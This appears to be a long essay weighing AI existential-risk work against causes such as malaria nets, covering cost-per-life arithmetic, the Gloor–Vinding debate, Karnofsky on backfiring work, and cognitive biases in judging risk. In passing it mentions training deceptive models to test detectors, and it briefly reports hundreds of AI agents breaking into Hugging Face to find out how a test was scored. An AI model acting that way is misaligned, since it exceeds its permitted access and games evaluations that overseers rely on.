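GiveWell, which looks for charities that save lives cheaply, has in recent years estimated that its top charities save a life for roughly $3,000 to $5,500. At $5,000 a life, $1 billion saves 200,000 people. To match that, the same money spent on AI has to lower the risk of extinction by 200,000 ÷ 8.2 billion, which is about 0.0024 percentage points, or one chance in 41,000. An ordinary donor's $5,000 has to lower it by one in 8.2 billion. Counting years of life instead of lives raises the break-even figure, because malaria mostly kills small children, who lose more years than the average person would. If a child loses 60 years and the average person 40, it rises by half, to about 0.0037 points.

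This is a small part of the total risk if the total is large. If there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone, $1 billion has to remove about one two-thousandth of the danger. If the chance is 0.12 per cent, as the sceptical forecasters estimate, it has to remove about a fiftieth, which is a lot to expect.

Nobody can measure how much a donation reduces the risk. Researchers can test malaria nets by giving them to some villages before others and comparing death rates, but they can't compare a world with the donation to one without it. Even if they could rerun history, they would need about a billion runs of each to reliably detect a fall from 5 to 4.9976 per cent. Donors therefore have to rely on results they can observe, such as whether a new method catches a deceptive model, and guess how much those results affect the risk.

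Someone might guess that a decade of safety work costing $10 billion would lower the risk by one percentage point, or 0.1 points per billion on average, which is far more than the break-even figure. But a doubter might give this guess a 1% chance of being right and otherwise expect the work to achieve nothing. By her estimate, $1 billion would lower the risk by only 0.001 points on average, so the malaria charity is the better choice. Both estimates are defensible, and the choice of charity depends on which is closer to the truth.

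80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, announced in March 2025 that it would concentrate on AGI. Readers argued about whether reducing existential risk was better value for money than other causes. One thought it could be the top priority only for longtermists, because GiveWell's charities and campaigns against factory farming looked better value in the near term. Another replied that campaigning might delay superintelligence at a cost of a few billion dollars per year of delay, or about $1 per year of healthy life.

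That price assumes that the campaign will succeed and that everyone would otherwise die. If $8.2 billion instead has a 1 per cent chance of winning a year's delay, and there is a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe to postpone, the price is $2,000 per year of life. The malaria charity saves a child with 60 years ahead for $5,000, or about $83 per year of life. A delay would be worth much more if researchers used the extra year to prevent the catastrophe altogether, so the answer depends on what they would do with it.

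### Gloor and Vinding on what to put first

In *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016), Lukas Gloor is mainly concerned with suffering, and he expects the far future to contain much more of it than the next few decades. He thinks it would be surprising if the best way to reduce suffering over all of time were also the best way to reduce it this decade. Work on the far future is likely to be neglected because politicians, scientists and companies mostly look a few years ahead.

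Gloor accepts that nobody can predict events centuries away, but he suggests influencing institutions that will still exist to respond to them. The founders of the League of Nations failed to prevent another world war, but their work helped shape the United Nations. Gloor calls AI "the ultimate lever" because a superintelligence would guard its goals more reliably than any government guards its constitution, and might stay in control for millions of years. The effects of other good work would fade as societies changed.

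Vinding, whose main aim is also to reduce suffering, replies that altruists have not thought hard enough about how much good the same time and money could do elsewhere. He thinks humans are more likely than a rogue machine to spread through space and could cause just as much suffering there. Ideas such as Christianity and liberalism have mattered as much as inventions, so changing people's values may be the best way to influence how they use technology. He also thinks that improving many fairly likely and fairly important outcomes can do more good than trying to influence one unlikely outcome with enormous stakes.

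To show how much he and Gloor disagree, Vinding divides Gloor's argument into eight steps and gives each step two probabilities, one for Gloor and one for himself. He chose the figures more or less at random within the range he thought each man would accept. With Gloor's supposed figures, all between 93 and 99 per cent, the whole argument has a 77 per cent chance of being right. With Vinding's own, between 1 and 40 per cent, the chance is about 4 in 100 million. If every step is given 75 per cent, the chance is 10 per cent, which Vinding says would still not justify putting AI above everything else.

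That does not follow from the probability alone. If an opportunity has a 10 per cent chance of existing and would do a hundred times as much good as the alternatives, its expected value is ten times theirs. Vinding's conclusion also depends on his claim that people could do nearly as much good by influencing futures in which humans stay in charge. His estimate is low partly because it relies on a long chain of steps, a problem Carlsmith noted, and partly because he doubts that a single machine would take over the world, which the danger does not require.

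Gloor's argument also has a gap. Altruists can improve how superintelligence turns out only if they are able to influence it and know which changes would help. Vinding's *Thoughts on AI pause* cites the writer Brian Tomasik, who gives a 52 per cent probability that AGI under human control would lead to less suffering than AGI outside it. For an altruist who shares that view and cares only about suffering, helping humans keep control is only slightly more likely than not to be the better choice. In a related post, Vinding adds that anyone hoping to influence the one system that ends up in charge has to guess in advance which system that will be.

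The two men disagree less about what to do. Gloor's suggestions include spreading concern for suffering and for unfamiliar kinds of minds, and he does not want everyone to do technical research. Vinding supports nearly all of Gloor's suggestions. He grants that AI deserves "some priority, even significant priority", and objects only to ranking it above everything else, so a donor could agree with him and still give half her money to AI work.

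### Work that backfires

Bostrom warned that solving some technical problems could make things worse if the solutions did more to bring powerful AI closer than to make it controllable. Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of GiveWell who now works at Anthropic, has the same worry about almost everything people do about AI. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he uses alignment research as an example. A promising method may draw people away from one that would have worked, or convince companies that they have solved the problem when they have not. Even a method that works perfectly could help a small group seize power with obedient AI.

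Karnofsky's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, thought that work on alignment or security, if it had any effect, was about 60 per cent likely to help rather than harm over the next few decades. Karnofsky thought that people trying to improve the whole long-run future should expect their chance of helping rather than harming to be less than one percentage point from 50 per cent.

Such odds greatly reduce the value of a donation. Suppose that spending $1 billion will either lower or raise the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. If q is the chance that it lowers the risk, the expected reduction is (2q − 1) × 0.01 percentage points.

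| Chance that the work helps | Expected fall in risk | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01 points | $1,220 |
| 60% | 0.002 points | $6,100 |
| 51% | 0.0002 points | $61,000 |

A donation that looked four times as good as the malaria charity is slightly worse if the odds that it helps rather than harms are 60 to 40, and only a twelfth as good if they are 51 to 49. But Karnofsky's low figure concerns the effects on everyone who will ever live, and he says that malaria nets would also be close to even by that standard. A donor who wants to save people now alive can reasonably use something like Wiblin's figure for both. She would still have to discount the AI work more than the nets, because no rival group thinks that withholding nets would save more children.

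That kind of conflict is common in AI policy. Limiting AI development to a few closely supervised projects would make a misaligned system easier to stop, but it would also give the people running those projects more power over everyone else. Spreading the technology widely would reduce that concentration of power but make a misaligned system harder to stop.

Karnofsky agreed that doubling every kind of safety work would be a much better bet than any single project, because some of the errors would cancel out. If 10,000 projects of equal size each had an independent 51 per cent chance of helping, there would be about a 98 per cent chance that more of them helped than harmed. In practice, many projects depend on the same assumptions, and if those are wrong, many of them will fail together.

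People disagree most sharply about whether to work for a company that builds frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day). Karnofsky thinks such a company can invent cheap safety measures that its rivals then copy, try out rules that governments could later impose, and tell the world what its systems can do. Critics reply that Anthropic, one of these companies, encourages its rivals to go faster, which may cancel out the good its research does. Karnofsky answers that most of the rivals don't want to slow down anyway. He expects that if everyone who shared his fears stayed away from these companies, progress would slow only slightly and the people left in charge would care less about safety.

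He admits that he has a large financial stake in Anthropic because his wife co-founded it. His argument is still serious, but it applies to the good an employee does as well as the harm. If a company could easily replace an engineer who makes its models more capable, it might also easily replace one who makes them safer. The best case for taking such a job is that the applicant would do safety work the next candidate would not. The case is much weaker for someone who would work on making the product faster and hope the company used its success well.

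### From two small institutes to a field

In 2014 philanthropists gave a few million dollars for work on the risks of advanced AI, and perhaps a few dozen people did that work full time. In 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for such research, which was more than the field's yearly budget. By the mid-2020s, according to informal counts, the field had more than a thousand people and philanthropic spending was above $100 million a year. These figures are rough because nobody keeps full accounts and people disagree about what counts as safety work.

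According to *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article on how people talk about extreme risks in public, discussion of AI risk had reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament before Britain held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Britain also set up what is now the AI Security Institute, with an initial £100 million. The leading AI companies employ their own safety researchers, partly because customers want models that follow instructions. But Bostrom's institute at Oxford, one of the two where the organised work began, closed in 2024.

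All this lowers the value of the next dollar, since the first people to work on a problem usually take the best opportunities. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of the total money ever spent lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points.

| Already spent | Fall in risk from the next $1 billion | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.1 points | $122 |
| $10 billion | 0.014 points | $890 |
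| $100 billion | 0.0014 points | $8,500 |

On these assumptions, AI safety would stop being a better use of money than malaria nets once spending on it reached somewhere between $10 billion and $100 billion, even though the danger would be hardly any smaller.

But researchers also have more to do now than in 2014. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that people once spent their time on theory or trying to persuade others to care, and seldom learned whether they had achieved anything. Now they can train a model to deceive and check whether a detector catches it. He listed 39 projects he would like to see. If a field has a hundred times as much money but progress on its problems is a hundred times easier, the next dollar may do as much good as before.

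The value of extra effort also varies greatly within the field. Karnofsky compares two kinds of computer security at ten companies with equally good models. If only three companies protect their models from theft, a hostile state can steal from one of the other seven, so the protection achieves very little until all ten have it. Spending on protection from sabotage does some good from the start, because even three protected companies would give the world three trustworthy systems where it might have had none.

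He also thinks the case for private donations has grown stronger. A few very large donors have paid for much of the field, and some groups cannot comfortably take their money. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder that Karnofsky helped found, has had ties to Anthropic through him. A group that evaluates Anthropic's models may want a donor without such ties. Small donors can therefore be useful even though the field already has a good deal of money.

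80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but kept advising people about many other causes. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, it explained that AGI by 2030 was plausible and that there was a chance to influence it before laws and habits became fixed. It would keep its old material and some non-AI jobs on its website, but do little or no new research into careers unrelated to AI. It admitted that it was "taking a bet" and that some people trying to do the most good should still work on other things.

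Some objections came from people who also worry about AI. One commenter who worked full time on AI thought that central organisations should not commit to a single cause when the ranking of causes was so uncertain. He pointed out that existential risk is not the top cause of most effective altruists, and cited a survey in which about 30 per cent said they would not have got involved if the movement had not focused on their own top cause. Another critic accused 80,000 Hours of "effectively saying the analysis is done". Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours quoted this criticism in a reply and answered that anyone trying to do good has to pick some intermediate aim.

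Koehler is right about that, but an adviser has more reason than a single donor to keep its options open. If it stops studying other causes, it will be slow to notice when one of them becomes a better choice. Karnofsky's history is a reason for caution. People told him that founding GiveWell made no sense for anyone who understood AI, yet he believes its success later helped AI safety a good deal. He still thinks AI is probably the best cause, though not by "orders and orders of magnitude", and he would not tell someone with an excellent opportunity in global health to leave it for a mediocre job in AI.

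### Whether the danger distracts from present harms

Other critics say that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does through biased decisions, false information and invasions of privacy. *Nature*'s editors made this complaint in 2023, and the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell have made similar ones. They suspect that companies like talking about extinction because a dramatic future danger makes their products look powerful and reduces the pressure on the companies today.

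Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens to individual readers. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five news items about AI catastrophe, present harms or benefits, except for a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the items would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how likely various effects of AI were and how much they would matter.

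In the first experiment, reading about catastrophe raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and their rating of its capacity for immediate harm by 0.18. In the second, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which gives the critics some support. But this result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the large number of comparisons, and the third experiment found no such fall. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophe.

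This is good evidence against the idea that one frightening article makes readers forget about biased algorithms. It is weaker evidence about politics, because a parliament has limited time to debate the two dangers even if people rate both nine out of ten. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can hide harms that researchers have already documented.

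In *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, the philosophers Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2026) divide the political version into four claims: that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and makes politicians legislate for machines that do not exist yet. For each claim, they ask whether the effect is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would draw effort away from present harms.

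Swoboda and colleagues find little support for any of them. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks, the opposite of what we would expect if the objection were right. The researchers allow that there may be some trade-offs. For example, a regulator worried about bias might make companies clean up their training data, which might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

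Their examples show that politicians can deal with both subjects, but not that each gets as much attention as it would have without the other. Testing that would require comparing similar governments that had heard different amounts about extinction. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. That is a reason to check the choice of examples, though it does not make any of them wrong.

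For altruists the trade-off is plainer, because a donor cannot spend the same £1,000 twice. 80,000 Hours said its decision would leave other causes more neglected. A donor who is thinking of switching to AI safety needs to compare it with the causes they fund now. Those are more likely to be malaria nets or animal welfare than work on biased algorithms, which such donors seldom fund.

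## Errors of judgement that need no motive

A donor comparing AI safety with malaria nets can get the answer wrong even if she has no preference between them, because people make predictable mistakes about rare events and very large numbers. Yudkowsky's chapter on bias is mostly a catalogue of these mistakes, drawn mainly from psychologists who study heuristics, the mental shortcuts that usually give a good answer quickly but fail in consistent ways.

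Some of these errors lead people to underrate a catastrophe and others to overrate one, so knowing that people are biased is not enough to correct an estimate of AI risk.

### Disasters outside living memory

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut that psychologists call availability. Yudkowsky describes research in which people thought that accidents killed as many people as disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many. A follow-up study of two newspapers found that people's errors correlated closely with how much each paper reported each kind of death (0.85 and 0.89).

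Availability may also explain why people who live on flood plains refuse insurance even when it costs far less than their expected losses. They treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. By stopping small floods, dams can make people feel safe and take fewer precautions, and the rare large flood then does so much damage that average yearly losses rise.

Yudkowsky expects people to underestimate the risk of human extinction because nobody can remember an example of it. Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence of safety, because anyone who looks back at history must be living in a world where people survived. Dams that stop small floods can make people less careful about large ones. Similarly, if companies keep containing small AI incidents, people may come to think of those as the worst that AI can do.

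Films offer plenty of examples of machines turning on their makers, and Yudkowsky complains that journalists mention *The Terminator* as if it were a historical case. News can also bring the danger to mind. Existential Risk Observatory's *24 of the us public is now aware of ai xrisk* describes surveys in which Americans listed three events that could cause human extinction within a century, and researchers counted the people who mentioned AI, robots or computers. The share rose from about 7 per cent in an early survey, according to Rethink Priorities, to 24 per cent in the latest. With samples of about 300 people, the latest figure could be wrong by five points either way, but most Americans still don't think of AI when they answer.

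### Knowing how it turned out

After a disaster, people tend to think that anyone could have seen it coming. Yudkowsky reports an experiment, based on a real lawsuit, in which Kamin and Rachlinski asked people whether a city needed to guard against a flood caused by a blocked drawbridge. Given only the information the city had at the time, 24 per cent thought precautions were necessary, but 57 per cent of a second group, who were also told that a flood had happened, called the city negligent. Telling a third group to ignore the outcome made almost no difference (56 per cent). Other researchers have found this hindsight bias many times, and it is one of the more secure results in the field.

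Hindsight makes past catastrophes look more predictable than they were, so people may expect the next one to give clear warning and think they can safely wait. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, there were signs of trouble with the rubber seals that failed. Yudkowsky points out that engineers would have had to deal with every warning that looked as serious as those signs to prevent the accident, which would have cost far more than fixing the seals alone.

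Hindsight can also make old warnings look better than they were. Bostrom and Yudkowsky deserve credit for the general prediction that systems would seek access nobody had given them, but not for foreseeing the break-in at Hugging Face. Neither had predicted that hundreds of agents would attack a company to find out how a test was scored.

A long run of good results can be just as misleading. Yudkowsky gives the example of an investment that earns $10 with 98 per cent probability and otherwise loses $1,000. On average it loses $10.20 each time, yet an investor has a 36 per cent chance of getting through 50 rounds without a loss. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with two Nobel laureates among its founders, lost more than $500 million in one day in 1998, in market conditions its model had treated as practically impossible. A technology that did some good every day and very rarely did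 enormous harm would also look safe for a long time.

### Stories with too much detail

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman invented a woman called Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 88 undergraduates to rank statements about her by probability. Eighty-nine per cent ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more likely than "bank teller". This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The students seem to have judged how well each description fitted Linda instead of how probable it was. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

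Yudkowsky also describes business students who were about to travel to Bangkok. On average they offered $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, $13.90 for insurance on both flights, and $7.44 for insurance on the whole trip. They offered the least for the cover that protected them most, presumably because it was the hardest to picture.

A story about AI takeover that names the laboratory, the month and the weapon can seem more likely than the bare claim that people somehow lose control. Detailed reassurance can mislead in the same way. Suppose someone says AI will be safe because of seven independent safeguards, all of which have to work, and each has a 90 per cent chance of working. The chance that all seven work is 48 per cent, but people usually guess higher. They usually guess too low when any one of several events would be enough. If there are seven independent hazards with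 a 10 per cent chance each, the chance of at least one is 52 per cent. Yudkowsky notes that extinction belongs to this second kind, since any one cause would be enough. Someone may therefore overestimate the one scenario she has read about and still underestimate the total risk.

Yudkowsky wrote that the conjunction fallacy had survived every experiment meant to disprove it. Later results are more mixed. Critics suggested that people who see both "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" take the first to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Collins, in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, quotes the reply that Tversky and Kahneman had also shown the statements to separate groups, and the feminist bank teller still ranked as more probable, with an average rank of 3.3 out of 5 against 4.4, where a lower rank means more probable.

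In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) also used separate groups, with 1,032 participants in all. One group estimated that, on average, 9.9 out of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, while another estimated that 18.8 were bank tellers and feminists. The effect did not appear with James, a rebellious dropout from an artistic family. On average, participants estimated that 18.4 out of 100 men like him were Republicans and that 15.2 were Republicans and artists.

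*On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* reports that participants made the error significantly less often when they had a mild incentive to answer correctly, and far less often when they could talk to each other, especially in groups of three. A person reading a gripping scenario alone is probably more prone to it than a group of forecasters checking each other's steps.

### Numbers that stick

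Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 per cent when the wheel stopped at 15, and 45 per cent when it stopped at 65. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people start from the number in front of them, adjust it until it sounds plausible, and stop too soon. According to Yudkowsky, warning people about this effect, called anchoring, or paying them for accuracy does little to reduce it, and people usually deny that the number influenced them.

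Anchoring has replicated well. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein and colleagues, 2014), a large project across many laboratories, repeated an anchoring experiment that FORRT's *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* lists as successfully replicated. Participants who first read that Mount Everest was higher than 2,000 feet guessed 11,800 feet on average, while those who first read that it was lower than 45,500 feet guessed 34,500. The true height is about 29,000 feet.

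Many people now hear a number for AI risk before they have thought about it. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon drew more than 110 million views in September 2026, and millions of people learned that researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10 or 20 per cent, sometimes far higher. Somebody who starts from 20 per cent and adjusts downwards because it sounds extreme may stop at 8 per cent, even if she would have said 1 per cent without hearing a figure. If she had first heard a sceptic's 0.1 per cent, the same tendency to adjust too little would have kept her estimate low.

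Even the form of a question can act as an anchor. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 American college graduates for percentages, then asked members of the same sample to complete "1 in X" after reading examples such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning.

| Median estimate for 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
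| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The first estimate fell by a factor of 750,000. People asked for a percentage may feel that 1 or 2 already means "very unlikely", while the lightning example encourages them to think in millions. The format changed and the examples were added at the same time, so the survey can't separate their effects. Either way, most of these people had no firm estimate to begin with.

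This matters for any estimate based on surveys, including the range of 1 to 20 per cent, because researchers nearly always ask for percentages. Experienced forecasters are more used to small probabilities, and many experts had thought about their answers beforehand, so the format probably affects them less, though it is unclear how much less. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that nobody yet knows the right way to elicit very low probabilities, and that the published figures could be too high or too low.

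### Liking or disliking a technology

People who know little about a technology often judge it by a general feeling that it is good or bad. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which Finucane and colleagues gave people information about either the risks or the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. People who learned that the benefits were high lowered their estimate of the risks, although they had learned nothing about risk, and those who learned that the risks were high lowered their estimate of the benefits. Time pressure made the effect stronger. Later researchers repeated the experiment and found the same pattern.

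This is likely to be a mistake for powerful technologies, because the abilities that make them useful also make them dangerous. Yudkowsky says he made this mistake himself. He expected greater benefits from AI than from any other technology, and he felt "not the least anxiety" about it until he had worked through the problems in detail.

The direction of the error depends on the person. Someone who loves what a chatbot does for her work may find it hard to believe that its successors could kill anyone. An illustrator who has lost commissions to image generators may readily believe it and also doubt that AI will ever cure a disease. Neither has learned much about alignment from her experience.

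### Two thousand birds

Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. On average, people offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. This is an example of scope neglect, in which people's concern or willingness to pay does not grow with the size of a harm. Kahneman and his colleagues thought people pictured a single exhausted bird soaked in oil and offered an amount based on how strongly they felt about it. Others have suggested that people pay enough to feel they have done something good, and that this amount does not depend on the number of birds.

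Economists disagree about how much the bird survey proves. The researchers had told people that even 200,000 birds were only about 2 per cent of the population, which may have made all three numbers seem small. In many other surveys people would pay more to prevent a larger harm, but seldom in proportion to its size. Yudkowsky cites a drinking water survey in which the number of deaths prevented rose 600-fold and the amount people would pay rose fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. If willingness to pay kept rising at that rate, people would pay only about four and a half times as much to prevent 8 billion deaths as to prevent 8 million.

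Scope neglect makes people underrate superintelligence more than most causes because so many lives are at stake. It also makes them underrate malaria, which kills hundreds of thousands of people a year but gets less attention than one child trapped in a well. The remedy in both cases is to calculate the expected value, but the calculation can still include the previous error, since the probability may have come from a headline.

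### Being too sure

Alpert and Raiffa asked people general-knowledge questions with numerical answers, such as how many eggs the United States produced, and had them give a range that they were 98 per cent sure contained the right answer. About 20 of every 1,000 answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did. Experts can do just as badly. Yudkowsky reports that seven internationally known engineers estimated how high an embankment could be before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed it.

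People seem to settle on a best guess and then fail to imagine enough ways it could be wrong. Training helps somewhat. In one experiment, feedback and an explanation of the problem reduced misses from 34 to 19 per cent, but well-calibrated people would have missed only 2 per cent. Some psychologists think experimenters exaggerate the problem by choosing questions that catch people out. Overconfidence does shrink when experimenters pick questions at random, but the future of AI is a hard question.

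Overconfidence is a reason to doubt anyone who is certain that AI is harmless or certain that it will kill everyone. Yudkowsky suggests that when an expert says "a million to one" without solid data or a proven model, the true odds are more like 20 to 1. This rule is too crude to apply to every claim, as he partly admits by noting that a lottery ticket really does have a tiny chance of winning. Yudkowsky himself once gave a 90 per cent chance that people would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, but by 2008 he thought the statement was "complete gibberish".

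People often underestimate how long their plans will take. Students predicted on average that they would finish their theses in 33 days, or in 48 if everything went as badly as possible, but they took 55. If AI developers are like these students, superintelligence will arrive later than they promise. Safety researchers probably also underestimate how long their own work will take, so the delay gives people extra time only if it is longer than the delay in safety work.

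### Smoke under the door

Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in forms. When subjects were alone, 75 per cent reported it. When three subjects were in the room together, at least one reported it only 38 per cent of the time. If each of the three had acted independently with a 75 per cent chance of reporting it, at least one would have done so 98 per cent of the time. When a subject sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10 per cent of subjects reported it.

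Yudkowsky gives two usual explanations for why people in a group do nothing. Each person hopes that someone else will step in, and each looks to see whether the others are worried. Since everyone tries to appear calm while they check, they all conclude that nothing is wrong. He thinks this may partly answer people who ask why so few are acting if an existential risk is real, since people may be waiting for each other.

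Bystanders are less passive outside the laboratory. In security-camera recordings of street conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, at least one person intervened in about nine cases out of ten, and somebody was more likely to help when more people were present. But AI risk, like a little smoke, is harder to recognise as an emergency than a fight is.

Copying other people can spread alarm as well as calm. A student whose friends all expect AI to kill them may take their fear as evidence, even though most of them got it from each other. Other people's reactions are some evidence if they have each looked into the matter separately, but very little if they are all copying the same few people.

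### How bad people think extinction would be

Yudkowsky suspected that people think about extinction differently from other harms. He noticed that people who would never hurt a child could hear about the end of humanity and wonder whether the species deserved to survive. He thought that when a catastrophe is that large, "people snap into a different mode of thinking", one that belongs to myths and films. He called this an anecdotal observation.

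In a 2019 study by Schubert, Caviola and Faber, *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, 78 per cent of 183 Americans said that human extinction would be bad, and most felt strongly that people should prevent it. This counts against the idea that most people stop caring when the number of lives at stake gets large enough. Still, a surprising number, about a fifth, did not call extinction bad.

Schubert and colleagues then tested Parfit's claim about how most people compare near-extinction with extinction. They asked people to compare two gaps in badness. The first was between no catastrophe and one that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and the second was between the 80 per cent catastrophe and one that kills everyone. They used 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 so that recovery would seem plausible. They counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they thought the second gap was greater.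 Other groups answered altered versions of the question.

| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | People whose top cause is existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or 100% of people die | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
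| A reminder to consider the long-term future | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Survival leads to a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The percentages cover only people who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. Schubert and colleagues think most people focus on the victims and don't consider the future unless someone mentions it. The results for the zebra and sterilisation scenarios support the first claim, since both scenarios draw attention away from people dying, although the effect of sterilisation on Americans narrowly missed statistical significance. The results with a reminder about the future support the second, but the reminder may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted.

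The usual answer to the plain question need not be an error. With 8 billion people alive, the first catastrophe kills 6.4 billion and the second kills 1.6 billion more than that, so someone who counts only present deaths is right to find the first gap greater. She makes a mistake only if she cares about future generations and forgot them. The large effect of the reminder suggests that many people had forgotten them. Participants who did better on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, but this is only a correlation.

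### Whether people would put its prevention first

Most people think preventing extinction matters but put other problems first. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that 63 per cent of 185 Americans agreed that preventing extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When another 251 Americans ranked it against seven ordinary issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. Asking about a problem on its own makes it seem more important, which is a good reason for altruists to compare causes side by side.

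Participants gave prevention a low ranking even though they did not think extinction was very unlikely. The median American put the chance this century at 5 per cent and the median Chinese participant at 15 per cent, but they said it would have to be 30 and 40 per cent, respectively, before prevention became the top priority. Few of the Americans thought the problem was hopeless, since 92 per cent of them believed that humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly.

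Coleman and colleagues tried two ways of changing these priorities. In one experiment, they first asked some people how likely the death of a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority, hoping that the comparison would make the scale of extinction clearer. The median threshold for extinction fell from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but people gave preventing extinction no more priority over schools and hospitals than before. In the other experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply probabilities by stakes. Their threshold and priorities hardly changed. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 per cent, compared with 12 per cent among people without the lesson.

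Scope neglect alone would not explain these results. If it did, making the scale clearer should have changed people's priorities. People may doubt that governments know how to reduce the risk by much, or think they owe more to the poor and sick people around them. Either view could be a considered reason for their priorities. Coleman and colleagues did not examine such views closely. They also asked about extinction in general, between 2022 and 2024, before most of the public had heard much about AI as a cause of it.

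## How motivated reasoning can delay accepting the case

An altruist deciding whether to put superintelligence first usually cares what the answer is, because it may mean giving up a career she has spent years building. If her wish to keep that career affects how she reads the evidence, she may accept the case years later than the evidence warranted, or never. Unlike motivated reasoning, neglecting the scale of a disaster or anchoring on the first number she hears can happen even when she doesn't care about the answer.

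### How people reach the conclusion they want

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) is still the standard account. People sometimes want the right answer, whatever it is, and use the methods of thinking they consider best, but at other times they want a particular answer and use the methods most likely to produce it.

Kunda thinks that people who want to believe something try to build a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and that they believe it only if they succeed. A student who hopes to do well at university may remember her good marks more easily than her bad ones, and then work out why someone with her personality ought to succeed. Her memories are real and her theory may be sensible, but she doesn't notice that she would have remembered other things if she had hoped for the opposite conclusion.

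There is little room for wishful thinking about whether the Earth is flat, but a good deal about superintelligence. An altruist who would rather not work on AI can point to Thorstad's argument that research gets harder, to Vinding's doubts about a takeover, and to experienced forecasters who put the risk at about 0.1%. She can reach the conclusion she wants without inventing anything, by stopping her search once she has found these. People can also disagree for good reasons on the subjects where motives can most easily sway them, so it is hard to tell motivated reasoning from reasonable disagreement.

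Trying to be accurate helps reduce bias if the effort starts early enough. Kunda describes experiments by Philip Tetlock in which people relied less on first impressions when they were told, before seeing the evidence, that they would have to justify their judgements to others. Telling them afterwards made no difference, presumably because they had already taken in the evidence carelessly. Trying to be accurate does little to reduce some errors, such as hindsight bias, because people who try harder still have no better method to use.

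### Harder questions for bad news

In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people they were testing them for an enzyme deficiency. Each person put saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see whether it turned green. Some were told that green meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People for whom this was bad news waited longer before deciding that the test had finished, and were more likely to test themselves again. They also rated the test as less accurate and thought of more unusual things in their recent lives that might have affected the result.

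Ditto and Lopez found the same thing when people judged a student's intelligence from a series of cards bearing discouraging facts. According to the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, in a passage reprinted by Decision Science News, people who liked the student kept turning over cards in search of something nice to say, while those who disliked him stopped after a few.

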